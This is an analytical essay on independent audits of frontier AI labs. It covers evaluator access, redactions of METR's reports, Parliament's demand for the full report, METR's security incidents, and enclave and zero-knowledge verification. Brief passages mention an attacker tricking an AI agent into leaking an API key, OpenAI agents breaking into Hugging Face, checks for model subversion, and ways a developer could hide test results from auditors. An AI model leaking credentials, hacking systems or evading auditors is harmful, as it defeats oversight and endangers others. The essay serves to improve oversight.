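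A refusal is as ambiguous as other kinds of silence, but OpenAI could make refusals easier to interpret by always giving a reason that Apollo could publish.

Asking for an attestation may also expose the employee who spoke to Apollo. If OpenAI has approved only a few people for such conversations, it may easily guess the source. Employees outside that group cannot speak to Apollo in confidence, because Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with them, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Korbak and colleagues warned after the autumn dismissals that their former coworkers had become afraid to speak, and this requirement is unlikely to reassure them.

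### Is this "employee-like access"?

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged on September 12 to give independent evaluators "employee-like access". In November, OpenAI instead offered "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", chosen according to what each assessment needed. Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessments' scopes were very narrow and that only two of the assessors seemed to be really allowed to talk to employees. She said none of them could see OpenAI's internal Slack. Access to Slack would help evaluators learn what to ask for, since employees may complain about a failed test there long before anyone puts it in a report. Korbak called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly.

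OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations had no standards yet and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. It added that assessors could ask to talk to employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to the tools and models that mattered most for assessing key safety claims.

OpenAI is right that standards are lacking, and Anthropic has said the same. But that does not explain why evaluators need OpenAI's involvement to talk to most of its staff, which is far from an ordinary employee's experience. Mowshowitz defends OpenAI more fairly, on the grounds that nobody forced it to run the pilots and that it chose credible partners. He thinks the pilots plausibly satisfy the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, but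 not Altman's stronger promise.

The table compares the main terms, leaving out Goodfire because it works mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

| | Hugging Face investigation | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | METR at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | 6 days | Ongoing | 4 months | Unclear | 6 weeks |
| Evaluators | 3 | 6 | 6 | Unclear | Unclear |
| Contact with company staff | Could ask about the data | Employee-like access promised, details unclear | Approved staff, others through OpenAI | Unclear | Unclear |
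| Systems and records | Transcripts, but no direct infrastructure data | Nearly the same tools as the company's risk team | Selected training, test and monitoring records | Transcripts and monitoring records from one run | Selected tests, past transcripts, safety documents |
| Models | Could not query the model involved | Unclear | Selected released and unreleased models and checkpoints | Checkpoints from one run | A handful, at least one unreleased |
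| Freedom to choose questions | Limited to the agents' conduct in the incident | Broad remit | Four set claims | Free within one run | Limited to OpenAI's alignment tests |
| Right to report limits | Reported its limits | Can report redactions and their effect | Yes | Unclear | Yes, including refused requests |

An evaluator's right to report limits on its access makes narrow terms less misleading. If Apollo finds no subversion during internal use, for example, it can tell readers whether it searched all the relevant transcripts or only a small selection. Transluce has the most specific version of this right. It can ask for more access during the pilot, and will publish what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. OpenAI will therefore face public scrutiny for each refusal. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* goes further, proposing that the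 developer grant every request unless it has a specific reason to refuse, and that it share any such reason with the evaluator.

This right covers only limits that the evaluator knows about. Transluce cannot report that OpenAI withheld a test it has never heard of.

Apollo has already complained publicly about its access. Its head of research, Alex Meinke, said on December 4 that OpenAI was treating the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). If that restriction applies to the whole pilot, Apollo cannot properly assess the claim about internal use, because that claim depends on what models did after training. If it applies only to the first stage, Apollo could still say whether that part of the training rewarded subversion, but not whether the rest did.

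## Who decides what evidence from an audit is published?

An evaluator that gets deep access to a company usually has to let the company remove some information before publication. In return, the evaluator sees far more than it would if everything it saw had to become public. The company can show its training records to a few outsiders without revealing them to competitors. But readers can no longer check all of the evaluator's reasoning.

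### What a company can do to a report

The terms vary a lot, even between the same evaluator and the same company. The table covers five of METR's publications from 2026.

| METR's publication | What the company could do | What METR told readers |
|---|---|---|
| *Frontier Risk Report*, May | Refuse to let METR use its non-public information | Except where the report notes otherwise, no redacted information was important to the conclusions |
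| Summary of tests of Claude Mythos 5.1, September | Edit the text, which METR then had to sign off | Anthropic had the chance to edit |
| Review on misalignment, October | Veto publication or redact any part | Anthropic redacted nothing |
| Assessment of research acceleration, November | Redact non-public information | Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |
| Review on automated research, November | Redact non-public information | The review describes every redaction that was important to the conclusions |

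The September summary appeared in Anthropic's system card, the document in which a developer describes a new model and its tests. METR (2026) wrote the first draft of the summary and agreed to the final text. Jurkovic and colleagues made minor changes to the October review after Anthropic's feedback but kept all their conclusions. They had started the review under older terms and expected the terms for later work to be different. On October 14, METR published the approach to transparency on which the redaction notices in both November publications are based.

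A company's formal power over an audit report is a poor predictor of how much evidence it will remove. Anthropic had the most power over the October review but removed nothing, and it removed most of the best evidence in November, when it had less power. The likely reason is that evaluators with deeper access can reveal more confidential information. The October reviewers had read only Anthropic's internal risk report, while the November team had also seen a great deal of internal data.

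A veto can also affect a report even if the company never uses it. If reviewers know that a company can stop publication, they may soften a harsh sentence before the company sees it. They could then truthfully report that the company had redacted nothing. There is no evidence that this happened in October, but a statement about redactions would not show it if it had.

Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported on October 13 that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish. The companies were concerned that findings could reveal trade secrets. Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026), which summarises the Reuters story, adds that Anthropic acknowledged approving reports from new evaluators and that OpenAI defended cuts as a way to protect confidential information.

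Anthropic has some reason to be stricter with new evaluators, since it cannot yet know how well they keep secrets. But new evaluators are also less able to resist unjustified redactions. METR can complain publicly and expect journalists to notice, while an organisation on its first assignment may need the company's goodwill to get a second.

### Four questions about redactions

In 2025, Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on the cuts it planned to make to its own report on sabotage risk. METR read the report with and without the redactions, and considered four questions:

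- What kind of information did Anthropic remove, and how much?
- Did METR agree with the reasons that Anthropic gave publicly?
- Did the cuts strike a reasonable balance between Anthropic's legitimate interests and society's interest in transparency?
- Were any of the cuts material to METR's disagreements with the report?

METR found the cuts relatively small. They covered technical details of how Anthropic filtered training data and trained its models, how the models differed across generations, and how its internal research was going. METR confirmed that Anthropic had marked each cut in place, which gave readers some assurance that the rest of the text was intact.

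Anthropic said it removed material to prevent misuse and to protect commercially sensitive information. METR agreed that these reasons covered everything removed and that competitors would plausibly have benefited from the details. It judged the balance reasonable because publishing any of the details would either have done little for transparency or safety or have caused harm.

The question about materiality was too narrow because it covered only METR's disagreements, while the most important redactions removed evidence that supported its agreement. METR accepted that risk was low for Claude Opus 4.1 based on redacted information about how that model differed from Opus 4. It also relied on a redacted estimate of how much effective computing power had grown. An evaluator who answered the question literally could have replied that no redaction was material without mentioning either of these.

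METR instead identified these as the only redactions material to its assessment of the claims, and recommended that Anthropic summarise what it had removed. Anthropic then added to the public report that it had shared the estimate and some details of the difference between the two models. This told readers that the estimate existed and which conclusion it supported, though not the number itself.

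These questions would suit most audits if the last one covered every conclusion. The evaluator can answer most of them by comparing the two versions. The question about balance is harder, because the evaluator must judge how much commercial harm a given amount of transparency is worth. METR's knowledge of AI risk does not make it an expert on the value of Anthropic's secrets, and it hoped to work with Anthropic again.

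### The evidence that Anthropic removed in November 2026

The redactions were much larger in METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. They concluded that, on well-specified tasks, Anthropic's models were probably getting better at about double the pace of the period between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

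The redactions covered most of the key evidence. Anthropic told METR that they were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It added that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove.

The main evidence still public is a trend in benchmark scores. Anthropic has its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that this score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before then, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

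Markus Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) points out that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, meaning that a year would contain between about 13 and 35 months of progress at the old rate. METR said that most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4.

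A reader with only the benchmark data therefore cannot tell a slight acceleration from a near tripling. METR's view that the rate had roughly doubled relied partly on evidence the public cannot see. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026; "RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI), METR had observed no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further. This conclusion matters for forecasting, but readers cannot see the reasons for it because Anthropic redacted the analysis of the various bottlenecks.

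Some much weaker evidence did reach the public. In informal Slack polls, where employees voted with emoji reactions, they said on average that Anthropic's most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Redacting by commercial value tends to remove stronger evidence and leave weaker evidence, because the details that best explain why a company is speeding up would also best help a competitor do the same.

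METR said that because of the redactions, readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Suppose the public evidence leaves a reader 60% confident that the rate has about doubled, and METR then reports that the redacted evidence also points to doubling. The reader's confidence should rise to 86% if they expect METR to interpret such evidence correctly 80% of the time, but only to 69% if they expect it to be right 60% of the time.

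Hiding the evidence is more of a problem because the evidence was unclear. METR said that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own staff and Anthropic's researchers were significantly uncertain about what it showed overall. Brinsa reports that the METR team was not unanimous on the main conclusion. Other experts might have sided with the minority, but they cannot examine the evidence the two sides disagreed about.

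The public still learned more than it could have found out alone, because METR was able to include data on models that Anthropic had not released. That data makes it much harder to argue that progress jumped once, with the Mythos model, but was otherwise no faster than before. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at released models could make that argument. He would have liked fewer redactions, but accepted them if METR could not have published the report without them.

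### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

In its other November publication, METR reviewed part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. METR read both the public and private versions, which gave different impressions of how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

In the public version, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". On August 14, Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported to investors that Anthropic did not yet believe its research was moving twice as fast.

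The private version was less definite. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR worked through the figures in the private version and found that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97 times. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

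The public sentence matched Anthropic's best estimate, so it was true as far as the company knew, but it would also have been true if the figure had been 1.2. A reader who knew only that the figure was between 1 and 2 might guess 1.5, which means research is 50% faster, while the indicator implied that it was 97% faster.

The public sentence also did not say how uncertain Anthropic was. If Anthropic thought there was a 35% chance that the true factor was above two, its best guess would still be "not yet", but readers would not know how likely the company thought it was to be wrong.

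The sentence could still be true despite METR's later estimate. The November figure compares the current pace of progress with an earlier period, and AI caused only part of the change. If AI caused 80% of an increase from 1 to 1.9, AI alone would have raised the rate to about 1.7, which is "not yet" two. The stronger criticism is that Anthropic gave the public a limit instead of its estimate, which was very close to that limit.

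Trade secrets are a weak explanation for this choice, because a competitor could learn almost nothing about how to speed up its research from the words "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor". But the difference between the private and public versions mattered to anyone judging risk. METR, which had seen the private version and a lot of other internal data, thought it plausible that Anthropic's models as of July 15 had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

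Readers know about the private wording because METR had access to it. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's review, and could have tried to keep the comparison out. But the correction took about twelve weeks, and a company improving its models twice as fast as before makes about as much progress in that time as it used to make in twenty-four weeks.

### Trade secrets and the case for public evidence

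Six weeks before the November assessment, METR's Ajeya Cotra had argued in a personal capacity for publishing much more. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) contends that it is too early for evaluators to focus on verifying companies' safety claims, because the claims are too vague to prove or disprove and no company's public claims cover all the important questions about losing control of AI. Cotra wants evaluators to investigate those questions as scientists would, and to publish as much of their evidence as possible. Outsiders would still have to trust that the evaluators were not lying, but could form their own view of what the evidence meant.

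Cotra expects three benefits. Companies would learn how their competitors handle practical problems such as monitoring, in enough detail to copy what works. Social and legal barriers make it hard for them to share these details privately. Scientists outside the industry could help set safety standards, and would probably strike a different balance between safety and speed, since a catastrophe would harm them but they gain much less from fast progress than the companies do. Readers could tell which evaluators were competent and which were too friendly to the companies.

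The November assessment shows why the last of these matters. Critics such as Gyges think METR is too close to Anthropic to be a real check on it. Publishing the evidence would be the best reply, because sceptics could then see whether METR had been too generous. Most of the best evidence is missing, so they can judge METR only by its reputation and the evidence Anthropic left in.

Anthropic's case for the redactions is strongest against the argument that competitors should learn from each other. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. If he is right, publishing them could increase the risk that METR was measuring.

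The disagreement is therefore about whether other companies would learn more about safety or about speeding up their research from a piece of evidence. Evidence of how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face is mostly useful for safety. METR published so much of it that Cotra, who worked on that investigation, thinks a careful reader can interpret it about as well as she can, but METR did not publish its prompts or code. Evidence of what makes Anthropic's research faster is useful for both safety and speed, so some redaction was probably unavoidable. The case for redacting a monitor's error rate, for example, would be much weaker.

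It is still hard to tell how far safety motivated Anthropic. Its chief executive called in September for the industry to slow down, and withholding methods that speed up AI development from competitors is consistent with that, but a company protecting its lead would do the same. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, noted that Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public later that month. Evidence of fast progress might have attracted investors but alarmed regulators, so the company's financial interest did not clearly favour hiding it.

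### Is a redaction notice enough?

METR's approach is a compromise between publishing everything and letting a company redact without comment. The company may redact material, but the evaluator tells readers whether the conclusions depend on what was redacted.

This works well when the redacted information was not important to the auditor's conclusions. In the *Frontier Risk Report*, METR stated that, except where it said otherwise, no redacted information from any of the four companies was important to its conclusions. A reader who trusts that statement can judge the argument from the published text. When the redacted information was important, as in November, the notice only warns readers how little they can check.

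A notice also gives a company little reason to limit what it withholds. Once METR has written that "a majority" of the best evidence is missing, the company can withhold another item without changing that sentence. METR's table partly fixes this, because each important item that Anthropic withheld makes the gap more visible. Requiring a separate reason for each item would also help, since the company would have to explain why a competitor could use that particular information.

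The August risk report shows a different weakness. Even if Anthropic had marked where the private version went further, readers could not have known that the missing words weakened the public sentence. Only someone who had read both versions could have told them. Evaluators who see both could therefore answer a fifth question, whether a reader of the public version would reach a different estimate from a reader of the private one.

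An evaluator could make a redaction notice more informative by stating what it would conclude from the public evidence alone, and then what it concludes from all the evidence. Readers could see from the difference how much they were taking on trust. METR similarly gave two judgements in its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, one based on the report's evidence alone and a different one based on all the evidence then available.

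However, the difference also reveals something about the hidden evidence. If the company has redacted a single number, readers may be able to estimate it. But they will learn little beyond which way the hidden evidence points if the evaluator's judgement combines dozens of documents and interviews. This would usually be a minor drawback, and a company that allows an evaluator to publish its conclusion has already accepted most of it.

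### Parliament asks for the full report

People with more influence than ordinary readers can also use a notice to learn what to ask for. On November 27, the British MP Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, asked Anthropic for METR's complete assessment of research acceleration. *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Byrne gave the company until December 4 to hand it over or justify each redaction. In the United States, Mowshowitz backed the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

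On December 4, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, Pip White (2026), replied that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but could not provide the unredacted report or the missing information. She said that the redacted material was highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. She also accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work", and called this a trade-off that Anthropic continued to assess. She gave one reason for all the redactions instead of addressing each one.

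Byrne (2026) wrote back the same day. He recognised the case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but said this did not prevent Anthropic from showing it to a parliamentary committee in confidence. He added that White's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety. He asked for a confidential copy by December 11.

Anthropic's reason does not directly apply to Byrne's second request, because a parliamentary committee does not train AI models and could not use the information to develop them faster. Anthropic could still object, though White's letter did not, that every extra reader makes a leak more likely and that METR's staff have more practice with this kind of material than members of Parliament do.

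The committee would probably struggle to determine how fast Anthropic's research is accelerating, because METR and Anthropic's own researchers found the evidence ambiguous. It could more easily compare the two versions and judge, for each cut, whether a competitor could use what Anthropic removed. METR publicly answered that question in 2025, when the redactions were small. In November, it relayed Anthropic's explanation but, according to Brinsa, did not endorse it.

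## How can an auditor see secrets without leaking them?

Anyone who sees a developer's secrets could leak them, including an auditor. The harm from a leak depends on the kind of access the auditor has.

White-box access puts the model's weights at risk if the auditor holds a copy. A thief who stole them could run the model freely and train away its refusals, and the company couldn't revoke the stolen copy as it could a password. Outside-the-box access mainly exposes trade secrets, such as training methods and release dates. It can also expose personal data, because training data and transcripts of real use often contain private details. Dangerous knowledge can leak even from black-box access if the company has switched off the safeguards for testing. An auditor who checks whether a model can help design a weapon ends up with transcripts of its best attempts and a login that would give a thief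 the same help.

These secrets also differ in size. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick has about 400 billion parameters, which take up about 200 gigabytes even when compressed to 4 bits each. A company has a good chance of noticing if a file that large leaves its network. A training method, however, may fit in one sentence, which an auditor will remember after leaving the building.

### Contracts, company computers and restricted interfaces

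A confidentiality agreement is the usual protection for secrets that people can remember. It lets the company sue after a leak, but only if the company can trace the source. It is weaker protection for model weights, since no nonprofit evaluator could pay what a stolen frontier model is worth. Brundage and colleagues suggest sharing some information with only part of the audit team, on site and under a restrictive agreement. The rest of the team then has to trust those members' judgement, much as the public has to trust the auditor's.

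Auditors can work on the company's own computers, as METR's team does at Anthropic, so that files stay on machines the company already monitors. But the company may then be able to see what the auditors are looking at and which tests they are preparing. The company also has to supply enough computing power. In the Hugging Face investigation, METR used roughly $400,000 worth of free credits for running AI models.

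A restricted interface lets an auditor test a model's internals remotely. The auditor sends code to the company's server, which runs it on the weights and returns only the results. To look for lies, for example, the auditor could send a probe and receive one score per reply, instead of downloading the hidden layers. To test fine-tuning, the auditor could upload training examples and then query the retrained copy, which stays on the server. Casper and colleagues call this "de facto white-box" access.

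The company can also limit how much data leaves the server. At one gigabyte a day, copying Maverick's compressed weights would take 200 days. The same limit would not stop an auditor from learning a trade secret.

Brundage and colleagues propose that an AI system summarise or analyse material that is too sensitive to share directly with the auditor. The auditor would depend on the summary being right. METR had this problem when it repeated a mistake from Anthropic's summary of its staff survey. An auditor could reduce the risk by choosing the AI system and the questions, and by checking a sample of its summaries against the originals on site.

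### METR's precautions and its two security incidents

METR has published a description of its precautions as of February 17, 2026. It sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, from public to siloed within METR, and marks documents and Slack channels with their level. Each unreleased model gets an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", which staff use even with colleagues who know which model it is. Only the researchers evaluating that model can query it or see its replies, and they work in a secret copy of METR's code. New staff practise handling awkward questions in mock interviews, and METR keeps a log of slips and near misses.

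METR warns about some slips that are easy to overlook. The name of a meeting may appear on a screen outside the room, or an employee may bet on a public prediction market about something METR knows privately. Even a denial can leak information. If an evaluator denies having access to two companies' new models but refuses to comment on a third company's, a listener can guess that the evaluator has access to the third.

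These rules limit what some of the people who know most about unreleased models can tell the public. METR, for example, tells its staff to base comments about AI companies only on public information. It also tells them to avoid sweeping statements, such as that no company is close to a given capability, except in official communications.

In August, METR (2026) described two security incidents from earlier in the year. In March, a researcher was running AI agents on a personal server, through an app written with AI. A flaw in the app silently disabled its login check. An attacker found the server and got one of the agents to reveal the key to METR's account for public models. Over three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 in credits. METR was slow to notice because its own evaluations use a lot of computing power and often produce errors. The credits were also free, and METR had no way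 to set a spending limit on the key.

In May, attackers who seemed to want access to frontier models searched METR's public systems for weaknesses and tried to trick its staff. Around the same time, METR had accidentally exposed a tool for querying a database of test transcripts, and a bug in the tool could have let outsiders read unpublished data. The database included some sensitive model outputs, though it was not supposed to. METR took the tool offline when it learned of the attack, then restored it a few days later without noticing the bug, which an independent security researcher eventually reported. METR believes the attackers neither found the bug nor reached any sensitive data.

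The silos limited the damage in March because the researcher had no sensitive access. They gave less protection in May because sensitive data was already outside the protected area. METR has since hired a security lead, separated its public systems from its internal ones and added alerts for unusual spending.

A developer deciding what to share with METR has some of the same difficulties as an auditor, since METR knows far more about its own security than the developer does. METR has a SOC 2 Type I certification, which covers whether security controls are suitably designed at a particular time. A Type II report would be better evidence because it covers whether the controls worked over a period of months. In March, a security consultancy also checked METR's findings and made its own assessment of the damage, so developers didn't have to rely only on METR's account.

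### Running the audit inside a secure enclave

Technical methods can reduce how much the two sides have to trust each other. One is the secure enclave, a sealed-off part of a computer designed so that even the machine's owner cannot read or alter what happens inside. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes research on a similar idea, in which only servers verified as trustworthy can read the data. One of its main purposes is to protect model weights.

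In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) showed how to run an audit in an enclave. Auditors have secrets too, such as their test questions. The method hides the model from the auditor and the test from the company:

1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the test, and the enclave starts up with software that anyone can inspect.
2. The enclave creates an encryption key. The hardware signs a statement of which software is running and which key it created, a step known as remote attestation.
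3. The company and the auditor check the signature. They then send the model and the test in encrypted form, so that only the enclave can read them.
4. The enclave runs the test and releases one overall result, along with a signed record that contains fingerprints of the model and the test. This record goes into a public log.
5. When customers use the model, it runs in another enclave, which stops if the model's fingerprint does not match the log. Each reply comes with a signature that links it to the audited model.

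The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B, a small model with 8 billion parameters, each compressed to 4 bits. At 1.84 tokens a second, producing 100,000 tokens would take about 15 hours and cost $5.80. On a graphics processor (GPU), the uncompressed model would take about 8 minutes and cost 12 cents, so the prototype was about 48 times as expensive. Most of the gap arose because the enclave had no GPU. On a comparable processor without an enclave, the cost was $2.61, so the enclave itself only about doubled the cost. Schnabl and colleagues expected that GPUs with built-in enclaves could reduce the total overhead to about five times.

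The compressed model that ran in the enclave answered 51.4% of questions correctly on a general knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model, which also had more room for text. An enclave can prove that the company made the compressed model from the uncompressed one, but not that the two are equally capable. A company could therefore get a genuine certificate for a model weaker than the one it sells.

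Both sides also have to trust the hardware's maker, which was Amazon in the prototype. They could repeat the audit on enclaves from several makers, which would make the results harder to fake but a leak more likely. If each of three enclaves independently has a 5% chance of being broken, the chance that all three are broken, which would be necessary to fake every result, is 1 in 8,000. But breaking any one of them is enough to steal the model, and the chance of that rises from 5% with a single enclave to about 14% with three.

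A single overall result is also a poor basis for judging a dangerous ability, because it does not show why the model failed. Releasing the transcripts would show why but could reveal secrets. As a compromise, the auditor's code could sort the failures by cause inside the enclave and release only the number for each cause.

### Proving which model gave an answer

A zero-knowledge proof lets a company prove that it carried out a calculation correctly while keeping some of the inputs secret, and it does not require trust in a hardware maker. The company first publishes a commitment, a kind of fingerprint that fixes the model's weights without revealing them. It then runs the model and produces a proof that the reply came from those weights.

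Checking such a proof takes much less work than redoing the calculation. Matrix multiplication, which makes up most of a language model's work, provides a simple example. Suppose a company claims that *AB* = *C*, where each matrix has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns. Recalculating *AB* in the usual way takes a billion multiplications. An auditor can instead choose a random column of 1,000 numbers, *r*, and check whether *A*(*Br*) = *Cr*, which takes only 3 million. If the arithmetic is modulo a prime of about 2 billion, as in some proof systems, a wrong *C* has at most a 1 in 2 billion chance of passing. Real systems use more elaborate random checks and mask the numbers so that the proof does not reveal the weights.

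South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) proposed using these proofs to show that a model with secret weights had achieved a stated benchmark score. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) presents ZkAudit, a system that also covers training. The company commits to its training data and weights, and proves that training on that data produced those weights. An auditor can then ask a question about either, such as whether the data includes a certain copyrighted work, and the company proves its answer. An audit cost as little as $10 for a simple recommender system and $108 for an image classifier. The company still had to reveal the model's architecture.

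Until recently, such proofs seemed impractical for larger models. In April 2026, *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) called them "computationally prohibitive" for models with tens of billions of parameters. In November, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which works on the 400-billion-parameter Llama 4 Maverick, partly because Maverick uses only about 17 billion parameters per token.

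Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that FlashProve processes about 110 tokens a second on one high-end GPU. Committing to the weights takes about 39 minutes and is done once per model. The proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is about 19 megabytes and takes about 17 seconds to check. The developers used the proof checker Lean to prove that the protocol is sound and keeps the weights secret, but they do not promise that the running code matches the protocol exactly.

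*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a rival system that proves a 4,096-token request to a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds. Its proofs are not zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 of them would reveal a closed model's weights. The system is therefore suitable for auditing open models, but not models whose weights must stay secret.

| System | Largest kind of model tested | Measured cost | Are the weights kept secret? |
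|---|---|---|---|
| ZkAudit (2024) | Small image and recommender models | From $10 or $108 per audit | Yes |
| Attestable Audits (2025) | 8 billion parameters, compressed | About 48 times the cost on a GPU | Yes, unless someone breaks the enclave |
| FlashProve (2026) | 400 billion parameters | 72 to 94 times normal running, per GPU | Yes |
| Sable (2026) | 32 billion parameters | 41 to 50 times normal running, or 6.4 cents per 4,096 tokens | No |

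The multiples are only roughly comparable, because each project measured against different software. They are far too high for a company to prove every reply it sends, but an audit needs far fewer proofs. At Sable's price, proving 1,000 requests would cost $64. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) likewise recommends full proofs for audits on demand, and sampling methods that take less computation for services that handle a constant stream of requests. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) tested a sampling method on a 7-billion-parameter model. The method cut proving time from minutes to milliseconds, but it gives a weaker guarantee.

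Proofs of training are much further from practical use on frontier models. Proving one fine-tuning step takes two to four minutes for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself, according to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026). If that ratio held for a three-month training run, the proof would take about 250 years on the same hardware. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) combines proofs of training for language models with audits of fairness and safety, but its benchmarks used synthetic inputs.

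### What a valid proof leaves out

Suppose the developer in the network example commits to its model's weights before the audit. The auditor asks the model 500 questions about hacking, and the developer proves that every answer came from the committed weights. After the release, the auditor opens an ordinary customer account, asks more questions and demands the same proof for each reply. If these proofs are also valid, the auditor knows, without seeing the weights, that the model it tested also produced the replies to the customer account.

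The auditor should demand proofs only after getting the replies. Otherwise, the developer could use the audited model just for requests it expects to need proofs for. If the developer secretly used a different model for 10% of requests, proofs for 30 randomly chosen replies would have a 96% chance of exposing it (1 − 0.9^30).

This example assumes that each proof covers a whole reply, but Solberg points out that a FlashProve proof checks only one token by default. An optional setting checks every token in a reply, but by a looser standard. A truncated reply also passes as complete, so a developer could end a transcript just before the model does something alarming. Sable's proofs cover the whole reply, including where it stops, and *FlashProve-Next* (2026) describes work on full-reply proofs that also keep the weights secret.

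The proofs also apply to a version of the model that calculates only with whole numbers. Ordinary models use decimal arithmetic, whose results can vary slightly with the hardware and the number of requests processed together. FlashProve's whole-number model and the 16-bit original chose different tokens as the most likely next one at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. The developer would therefore have to use the whole-number version to answer customers too, or many genuine replies would fail the check.

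The break-in test is harder to prove than a set of questions. Solberg tested Sable on up to 16,384 tokens at once, and FlashProve's tests used 1,024, but a long hacking attempt can use far more. A proof of the model's calculations also doesn't cover the practice network, the tools or the filters around the model. The developer could prove that the model wrote every word and still have tested it on a network where a fault made success impossible.

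Faster and broader proofs would solve some of these problems, but they would not reveal missing records. Suppose the developer supplies valid proofs for the 300 failed break-ins but leaves out the other team's 6 successes. Every proof passes, because the failures happened. The auditor could use a method like ZkAudit's to check whether the developer's committed test log contains a successful break-in. But if the developer left the successes out before committing to the log, it could truthfully prove that the log contains none.

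ZkAudit gives better protection against omissions from training data. If a developer trained on an extra dataset and left it out of the commitment, training on the remaining data would normally produce different weights, and the developer could not prove that it produced the real ones. This protection does not cover training that happened before the proof begins, such as the earlier training of a public model that the developer started from. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues also caution that their method does not protect against manipulation of the data itself. Test results are easier to hide than training data because testing does not change the weights.

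A developer could make test results harder to hide by committing to them automatically as each test runs. In a simple version, every log entry includes a fingerprint of the previous entry, and the auditor regularly receives the latest fingerprint. If the developer later deleted the 6 successes, the remaining entries would no longer match the fingerprints the auditor held. The developer could still run a test on a machine not connected to the log. To find such a test, the auditor would have to compare the log with computing records or hear about the test from an employee.

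## What does the law require developers to give auditors?

Unless a law or contract forbids it, a developer that keeps a test off the record can also refuse to show an auditor the computing records that would reveal it. Most rules on frontier AI require developers to give documents to a government or to make honest public statements, but auditors get only what the developer agrees to share. The strongest right of access now in force comes from a European law on large online platforms, which was written mainly for social media, shopping sites and search engines.

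### What the European Commission can demand

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that build general-purpose models to keep technical documentation on each one and give it to the Commission's AI Office or a national authority on request. The documentation must cover the model's design, its training data, the computing power used to train it, and its test results. Companies whose models pose "systemic risk" must describe their tests in more detail, including any attempts to make the model misbehave. The Act presumes such a risk when training used more than 10^25 operations. The public gets much less, mainly the training-data summaries that the AI Accountability Lab scores.

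In the network example, the Commission could ask for the records of the 300 failed break-ins. If the developer's documentation left out the other team's 6 successes, the Commission could use Article 91 to request any further information it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its purpose, a deadline and the possible fines. A developer that intentionally or negligently supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

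The word "negligently" matters because many omissions are unintentional. A company could be liable for an employee's sincere but incomplete answer if it should have checked with other teams first.

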